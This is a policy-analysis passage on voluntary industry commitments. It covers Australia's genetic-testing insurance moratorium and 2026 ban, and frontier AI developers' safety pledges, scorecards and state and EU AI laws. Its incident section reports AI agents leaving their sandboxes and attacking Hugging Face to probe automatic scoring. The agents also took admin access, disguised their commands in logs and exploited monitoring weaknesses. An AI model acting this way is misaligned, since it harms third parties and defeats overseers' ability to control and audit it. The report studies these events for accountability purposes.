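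One respondent, a 43-year-old woman, had a variant in the *BRCA2* gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She had never had cancer, her ovaries had been removed, and she went for regular breast scans. An insurer still refused her life cover and gave no reason. The moratorium required insurers to consider such precautions, but she could not tell whether this one had done so.

There is some evidence that insurers breached the moratorium. The project's researchers said they had found insurers asking applicants for genetic test results that it put off limits, according to Insurance Business' *CALI responds to calls for ban on genetic test results*. Their final report did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the cases.

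By February 2024, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), the national complaints service for financial customers, knew of no complaints about the moratorium. This is weak evidence that insurers complied with it. AFCA's *Use of genetic testing results in life insurance underwriting* (2024) explains that its rules generally stopped it from considering complaints about refused cover. In the patient survey, 84% of respondents had never heard of the moratorium, and people rarely complain about breaches of a rule they don't know about.

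The gap in coverage is much better documented. Two-thirds of the patients thought people should be able to buy at least A$1 million of life cover without revealing a result, and one called the A$500,000 limit "tokenistic" because most buyers had bigger mortgages. For *Health professionals' views and experiences of the Australian moratorium on genetic testing* (2022), Dowling, Tiller and colleagues interviewed 23 doctors, genetic counsellors and other professionals in early 2021. Thirteen said the limits put patients off testing, a problem that could occur even if insurers followed the moratorium perfectly.

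Distrust was even more common. Nineteen of the 23 professionals were concerned that insurers regulated themselves, mostly because they did not trust companies with a commercial interest in the results. The other four saw no need yet for government regulation, and several interviewees had seen no discrimination since the moratorium began. The interviews are better evidence of what people feared than of how often insurers broke the rules, but fear can stop a patient from taking a test even if every insurer follows them.

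The moratorium helped some people. Counsellors described patients who felt able to go ahead with a test because they could still get a reasonable amount of cover. But 42 of the 54 survey respondents who had heard of the moratorium said it did not influence their decision about testing.

The A-GLIMMER Project's *Final Stakeholder Report of the Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* concluded that the moratorium was inadequate and that a legal ban should replace it. The evidence supports the first conclusion. Although the industry had fully adopted the moratorium, nobody had measured compliance well, and people were still avoiding genetic tests.

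The second conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because insurers could have raised the limits themselves. The FSC had recommended a moratorium because it was flexible, yet three years later Monash University's *A-GLIMMER Interim Stakeholder Report* (2022) was still criticising the A$500,000 limit. A voluntary promise is also weak here because insurers can withdraw it after someone has been tested. A woman who takes a test at 25 may not apply for insurance until she is 40.

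### The 2026 Act

The government announced a total ban in September 2024, and Parliament passed it on 1 April 2026. The Act received royal assent a week later and took effect on 8 October (Cueto, 2026, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*).

| | Moratorium | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Life cover protected | Up to A$500,000 | Any amount |
| Who enforces it | The industry | The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a public regulator |
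| Penalty | None in law | Up to A$1.65 million |
| Complaints about refused cover | Mostly outside AFCA's rules | AFCA can hear claims that an insurer misused genetic information |
| Review | By the industry | Required by law every five years |

Under the Act, an insurer must not consider protected genetic information that it, or anyone helping it assess the customer, has requested or used to judge the risk. This information includes whether a customer or a relative has had a test, plans to have one or has been advised to have one, according to Clyde & Co's *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026). Even recommending a test counts as requesting the information. A breach is a criminal offence even if the insurer did not intend it, and ASIC can seek the larger civil penalty instead. An insurer can use a result if the customer consents in writing, but not to the customer's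 disadvantage.

Insurers can still ask about diagnosed diseases and family history. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the Senate inquiry that insurers might get around the ban by inferring a genetic risk from someone's medical care, such as frequent cancer screening.

The Act also does little for people who already pay more because of a test result. It applies to an old policy only if the customer and insurer change, extend or reinstate it. Tiller told the inquiry that these customers had honestly declared their results and now had to choose between keeping a bad deal and applying again at an older age. The minister responsible had said he would work with insurers to help them, but Tiller knew of no progress and did not want to rely on another voluntary arrangement.

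### Why the insurers supported it

The Council of Australian Life Insurers (CALI), which represents every life insurer in the country and took over the industry code, supported the ban. CALI says in its *Amendments to AFCA Rule C.1.4b) and d)* (2026) that it has consistently advocated for a ban and that the industry never intended to deter people from testing. But the industry's previous representative, the FSC, preferred a moratorium in 2019. The earlier theory of pre-emption fits this history fairly well. Insurers offered a limited promise a year after a parliamentary committee called for a ban, and the ban came seven years after that promise.

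CALI told the Senate inquiry that the law would strengthen confidence in both genetic testing and life insurance. It also welcomed provisions letting insurers keep asking about diagnosed diseases and family history. Insurers therefore gave up less information than the word "ban" suggests. A law also protects any insurer willing to ignore test results. If its competitors kept using them, the customers with the worst results would go to that insurer.

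CALI was less enthusiastic about the complaints process. It wanted AFCA to consider only whether an insurer had asked for or used protected information, and then send the case back to the insurer for a new decision. It also objected to complaints based on an unfavourable decision without evidence that the insurer had used a genetic test result. Requiring such evidence would stop customers from treating every refusal as a genetics case, but the insurer usually holds the evidence, so a refused customer may have little beyond the refusal itself. Libatique (2026) reports in *Brokers take note as AFCA gains power to hear genetic testing complaints* that AFCA's new rules give customers a formal way to complain.

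The Financial Advice Association Australia made the main objection to the ban. It told Parliament that people with worrying results could now buy as much cover as they liked, and that other customers would pay for the extra claims. ifa's *Genetic testing ban draft legislation revealed* described the association as relatively isolated in its criticism, but the objection is sound in principle. The same problem raised the price to A$675 in the example, and the Act sets no limit on cover to prevent it.

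The size of the effect is uncertain. The example leaves out family history, which already reveals some of the risk, and people who know their results may take precautions that reduce claims. Dowling and colleagues note that private life insurance has survived in many countries that restrict or ban the use of genetic results. The five-year review could check whether premiums rise in Australia.

### Why Britain's code has lasted

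Britain has used a voluntary code since 2001. Under the Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance, insurers don't use predictive test results, except those for Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, when someone wants more than £500,000 of life cover. A British woman with a *BRCA2* variant can buy £1 million of cover without revealing it. Under the Australian moratorium, an insurer could have asked for her result if she wanted more than A$500,000 of cover, which was then about £270,000.

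The British government is also a party to the code, and its reviews are public. The code is therefore closer to co-regulation than to the Australian moratorium, which insurers wrote and ran alone. If British insurers broke the code, the government could replace it with a law. That gives insurers a reason to keep to it and probably makes it more believable to patients.

But a code can last without working well. Researchers recorded unjustified discrimination in Britain in the 1990s, and Tiller and colleagues found no studies of whether it continued after 2001. Britain may have a better code, or it may have had less scrutiny than Australia, where the government paid researchers to look for problems.

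Comparing Australia with Britain alone cannot show which difference mattered. Britain's code had both wider coverage and government involvement, so either could explain why it lasted, as could differences in politics or in how people buy insurance. Singapore is a useful third case because its government backs a moratorium with financial limits. Above those limits, insurers can ask only for certain predictive tests, according to the Ministry of Health's *Moratorium on Genetic Testing and Insurance*. If patients there trusted the moratorium as much as British patients trust their code, government backing would look more important than unlimited cover.

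Ireland's experience with cancer survivors is closer to Australia's. In 2023 its insurers agreed to disregard most cancers seven years after treatment ended, for mortgage cover of up to €500,000. A new law has cut the wait to five years and raised the limit to €650,000, according to The Journal's *Cancer survivors now have 'right to be forgotten'*. The insurers' association welcomed the law. In both countries, lawmakers built on the industry's rule and went further than insurers had on their own.

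Researchers can now get better evidence from Australia if genetics clinics there record how many patients decline a test because of insurance. They could then compare the years before and after October 2026. It would still be unclear whether the legal penalties or the removal of the A$500,000 limit caused any fall, because both took effect on the same day.

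## Have frontier AI developers kept their own safety commitments?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have kept some of their safety commitments, mainly the less demanding ones. By June 2026, four of the leading developers had weakened or dropped what was probably the most demanding one, a promise to stop work if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. One of the four, OpenAI, then halted part of its training twice before the end of September, after its models had broken into another company's systems. There are no reports that a statute required the halts.

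### What the developers promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to look for dangerous abilities by attacking their own models ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, guard their models against theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

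These commitments did not cover the products the companies were already selling. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than each company's own best. The companies also meant the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised governments that they would publish frontier safety frameworks, in which each developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has safeguards against that use. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic calls its framework the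 Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

The industry also has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, but it has no known system for inspecting or grading its members like the one INPO has for nuclear plants.

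No company can change the text of the White House or Seoul commitments alone, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty. A developer can rewrite its own framework whenever its managers agree. Each developer checks its own compliance, sometimes with evaluators it has invited, and everyone else has to rely on what it publishes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and judges these voluntary commitments to have the weakest design. It includes them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

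### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

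The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with four points (13%).

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. Others may have had good reason to keep quiet, since fully describing their security could help a thief. But for every requirement in this area, at least one company showed publicly that it complied, so the rest could probably have disclosed something.

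The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. However, half of them had no model that produced either, and Wang and colleagues still gave them the points. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 47%. All 16 companies met the requirement to report what their models could do, but such reports also help advertise the models.

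Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. As with the consumer genetics code, these scores don't show that the promises changed what the companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study didn't score companies before they signed or include any that never signed, so there is nothing to compare the 53% average with.

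A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and points could be awarded generously. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got credit on security partly for describing a secure research environment. About 18 months after the period the study covered, OpenAI's own models gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The commitment concerned the theft of model weights, a different problem, but the documents could not have shown anyone how well the company's security would work.

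### The 2026 grades

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. They gave these grades:

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
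| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | New in 2026 | F | F |

These grades measure how safe the panel thinks a company is, not whether it keeps its commitments. A company that has made no commitments can still get a failing grade. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean little.

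The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were also the four that did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They may have had little to report, or not answering may have lowered their scores. Mistral said the method did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Some companies have become more open, however, and five answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

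The panel's comments on who can overrule safety staff are more useful than the grades. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not tell which body within Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had set danger thresholds but had no procedure for applying them to release decisions. All three companies had written frameworks, but the people under the most pressure to release a model could apparently decide whether to follow them.

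The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some of these frameworks are therefore poor evidence of what developers would do without a law.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do, even though a developer that pauses must still pay for staff and data centres and may lose customers to rivals. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

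A serious argument for such a condition rests on the same free-rider problem that the scooter companies faced. If a careful developer holds back a model and a less careful rival builds an equally dangerous one a few months later, the public may be no safer, and the careful developer will have less influence over the industry. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so, as Anthropic did, rather than leave the promise on its website.

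But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, so their existence was not new information. The new condition also removes the restraint when it is most needed. If every developer adopted it, at most one company at a time would have to pause, because only one could have a significant lead over all the others, and in a close race none would. A developer would also have to judge its own lead with limited knowledge of what its rivals had built but not released.

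The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the panel's finding, because a company can withdraw a promise to pause without planning an unsafe release.

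The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade, partly because Anthropic had committed to outside audits. Nobody has shown that the old rule would have forced Anthropic to pause in 2026, so the company may not have broken any promise. But the developers changed the rule before anyone could see whether they would keep it under pressure. FamilyTreeDNA lost its place on a list, but a developer that rewrites its own framework does not face even that penalty.

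### Agents that left their test environment

The best-documented failure of 2026 began in July with a safety test at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. The models ran as agents, so they could take a long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI put each agent in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep it off the internet and out of contact with the other agents.

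The isolation failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

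Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), without any person telling them to, they obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, copied some private test data to a public page, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

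It isn't clear that OpenAI broke a specific promise. It had promised the White House that it would test models for cyberattack abilities, among other things, and it was doing so. But it ran these tests without the safeguards it used in its public products and without its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

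Developers' existing promises mostly covered what they would do before releasing a model, so they gave little guidance on the risks of testing one. The Future of Life Institute's panel had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely. The institute published this advice on 7 July, a day before OpenAI restarted the tests.

### Who knew, and who told whom

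OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal service, then repairs the service |
| 8 July | Agents re-establish contact with each other |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
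| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI quickly told the public, within about a day of making the connection. It also published the timeline, extracts from the agents' reasoning and an admission that it should have responded earlier, none of which makes the company look good.

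The warning signs spread much more slowly inside the company. About eight weeks passed between the first observation in late May and OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July repair did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. With investigators already looking for the culprit, OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Its quick announcement is therefore weaker evidence of openness than an equally quick one about an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

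In a separate disclosure that July, OpenAI described an internal model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models would have stopped. By late October, after reviewing its models' past activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. That total does not distinguish serious break-ins from trivial ones.

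On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came at least three months after the first of those tests, a longer gap than OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI let investigators examine

OpenAI had no known obligation to invite METR, but it hosted the team of three at its offices for six days, rather than the two initially planned, and gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

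OpenAI described the agents' attempts to find solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's report also mentions the scoring, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

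OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out both the warning in late May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what OpenAI planned to change, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR could not check who knew about the agents' behaviour or why nobody stopped it sooner, which are the questions that matter most for judging the company.

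OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone next time. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. I expect any evaluator that needs an invitation to face the same problem, however honest its staff.

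The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained passages where an agent had successfully disguised which command it ran, though always on a small scale. The software under test had altered the record of its own test, whereas at Randox people had falsified the data. Investigators of future incidents therefore cannot simply trust the logs.

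In a second review, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring system. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

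Other developers have accepted some outside scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. These four companies also have the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. The companies with the worst grades did not take part, and who stays out matters, as it did with Responsible Care's later recruits.

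METR now wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents and assess whether a developer's planned fixes would work. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Rost uses a definition of accountability that goes further, requiring that outsiders can observe the conduct and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. OpenAI voluntarily allowed much of this observation, but the investigators it invited had no power to demand an explanation or impose consequences.

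### Two halts in training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced both steps on 18 August and also attributed them to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in the company's Preparedness Framework.

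The halt was real but partial, as smaller training runs and tests continued and some work resumed fairly quickly under new controls. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and later said it had restarted that run on 28 August. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure, but said its expanded monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends.

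In another escape in September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a second time. It set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also barred internet access during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

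Finding and repairing those flaws is good evidence that the second pause achieved something. But the pause was short compared with the weeks or months that METR thinks a full investigation could need. OpenAI also decided for itself when its defences were good enough, whereas Philadelphia Electric needed the nuclear regulator's permission to reopen Peach Bottom. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

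Developers showed restraint in other ways too. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external tests of its models' cyberattack abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's decision is the most interesting of these because the company gave up sales over a problem it found in its own tests.

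### Why a developer would stop

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that its own systems were at risk. The agents had reached passwords and other secrets in its research infrastructure, and a company has good reason to shut down software it cannot control on its own computers. Self-protection may also explain why Responsible Care did more for safety than for pollution. If OpenAI was mainly protecting itself, its pauses are a poor guide to how it would handle a model that endangered the public but not the company.

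Reputation and customers probably mattered as well. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their files would want to know whether they could trust those agents. OpenAI was careful to say that the incident had not affected customers' data or its products. Even if no AI statute applies, a company whose software breaks into someone else's computers may also face lawsuits and official inquiries. Pausing alone also avoided the antitrust risk of agreeing on a pause with rivals.

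OpenAI's managers may also have believed that continuing was too dangerous. The company applied its new monitoring rules to all use of Astra with tools, well beyond the kind of test that had gone wrong, and accepted the lasting burden this created. A company interested only in appearances might have done less. But the danger to its systems, the bad publicity and the legal risk all arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from the pauses which was decisive.

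The events of late May are a rough comparison. OpenAI staff saw similar behaviour on a smaller scale then, but training continued. No outsider knew about it, and no other company had complained. The warning apparently never reached the people who led the response in July, so weak internal communication may explain this better than weak motives. Either way, the company's own rules did not stop the work until another company had suffered the damage.

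OpenAI's written framework was also a poor guide to its conduct. The reviewers had found by June that the company had weakened its promise to pause, yet it paused in August and again in September, which was more than they would have expected. However, a promise to pause at a danger threshold is meant to prevent harm, and the first halt came after the attack on Hugging Face, though the concern about Astra made it partly preventive. The shelved release is closer to what the original pledges described, but OpenAI's public commitments do not guarantee that it would make the same choice if a rival were about to release a better model.

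## What do statute, audit and licensing add for frontier AI developers?

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves and can change. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the Illinois law adds a yearly outside audit. The European Union can fine a developer a share of its turnover. None of these jurisdictions requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

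### Laws that make a framework binding

California's governor signed SB 53, the first of these laws, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which is very similar, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also forbids the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements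 were reasonable and made in good faith.

These duties matter because a developer could previously ignore its framework without breaking any AI law, and they also apply to companies that never signed a voluntary commitment. But neither law creates inspectors who can visit a developer or test a model. The states receive documents, including regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and otherwise depend on journalists, competitors and employees to notice a breach. California protects whistleblowers who report serious dangers (Governor of California, 2025).

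Only the state attorney general can sue under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Earlier versions of both laws allowed larger penalties. SB 53 once had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. The original RAISE Act, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

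New York has a better arrangement than California for funding its regulator and updating its rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the scheme, and large developers will share its costs. The office can also write rules that require more information, such as what a developer did after an incident. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but cannot make the changes itself.

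The federal government could still override the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's law was still due to take effect on schedule when Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* was last checked, on 24 October 2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI has a commercial reason to support a single standard, since one set of rules costs less to follow than many and also binds its large competitors.

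### Incidents that may not count

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. Harm is catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Before passing the law, California's legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

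The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face does not clearly fit these categories, because nobody is known to have been hurt. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents disguised their commands, so a lawyer could argue that the developer had to report the attack, though another could reasonably argue the opposite. If the reporting law is unclear about one of the best-documented incidents of 2026, it will probably miss many less obvious warning signs.

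Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may learn little. New York exempts these reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2028. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more incidents, but it prevents customers from telling which developer had one.

### A yearly audit in Illinois

Earlier proposals in California included outside audits, which legislators then dropped, according to Steptoe's summary of the state's law, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Illinois went further the next year with SB 315, the first state law to require an independent audit of frontier developers. The Illinois House passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety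 Law*, 2026).

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials without redactions. The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report.

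A competent auditor could discover that a developer skipped a promised test, or that managers approved a release before the safety team had finished its review. The state probably wouldn't learn either from the developer's website. But under the law, the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework, and a weak framework is easier to comply with. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar limitation because they certified management systems rather than emissions.

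The developer also controls much of what others see. It can remove trade secrets and security information from the published report, and the law gives state agencies access to a redacted copy too. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These limits make sense when the files describe how to attack the company's systems or misuse its models. But the state may find it hard to tell whether a redaction was necessary or merely suited the developer.

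A developer that fails to get an audit, or breaks its own framework, risks the same penalties as in New York. A critical audit does not bring an automatic fine, because the attorney general would still have to sue. The report may have more effect on customers, though DLA Piper (2026) notes that the effect on companies selling products built with the audited models is still unknown. If large customers refused to buy from a developer with a bad audit, it could lose far more in sales than in state penalties.

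### California registers the checkers

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to MLex (2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to certify "independent verification organisations" by January 2028, according to an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. These organisations will assess the risks of AI models.

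Another article on the senator's website describes the two laws as the infrastructure for a voluntary review system. A developer that doesn't want to know how its safeguards would do in an outside test can choose not to hire anyone. MLex quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who thinks 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and expects the laws to lead to compulsory audits.

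Until then, the main reward for taking part is probably commercial. A certified assessment could reassure a bank that wants to let AI agents into its systems, or help a developer negotiate with an insurer. It could also prepare the developer for Illinois's requirements. These rewards are largest for developers that expect a good result, so customers may learn most about the companies that least need checking.

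A government could attract more developers by protecting them from lawsuits. One Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This kind of protection serves the public poorly because it would most benefit the developers most likely to cause harm, and they could get it by publishing documents without passing an outside test. Protection that depended on passing a demanding assessment would be easier to defend, although people harmed by an approved model would still lose a way to get compensation.

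An earlier version of SB 813 would have created minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety well above the minimum, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The advanced standards would have given careful developers a way to distinguish themselves from those that only met the minimum. The same version called for procedures to suspend auditors, so an auditor could have faced a penalty even if its client was happy with the work.

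### Europe's code and its fines

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of these systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had power to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

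Public money pays for this supervision, so the developer does not choose its supervisor. But the Commission needs a developer's cooperation, or good evidence from elsewhere, to know where to look.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers more detail on how to comply. It is a form of co-regulation: independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission approved it in 2025. Meta declined to sign the Code that year, but it must still obey the Act and show another way that it does. FamilyTreeDNA had no such duty after it lost its place as a supporter of the consumer genetics code.

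The Code also covers incidents that the American state laws might miss. Its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one has been injured.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are less confident in the arrangement. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they argue that the Act gives developers wide discretion and lets industry help set the standards, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on sale, although an agent can adapt and take long series of actions that nobody tested. Enforcement is split between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which could delay a response while officials work out who is in charge.

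These objections don't make the European rules weaker than the American ones, which also rely on developers' own frameworks. The Commission at least has the power to take a dangerous model off the market. No one knows whether it would use that power against a popular product. It had not announced a fine under these rules by October 2026, but it had gained the power to impose one only a few months earlier.

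### Evaluators inside the company

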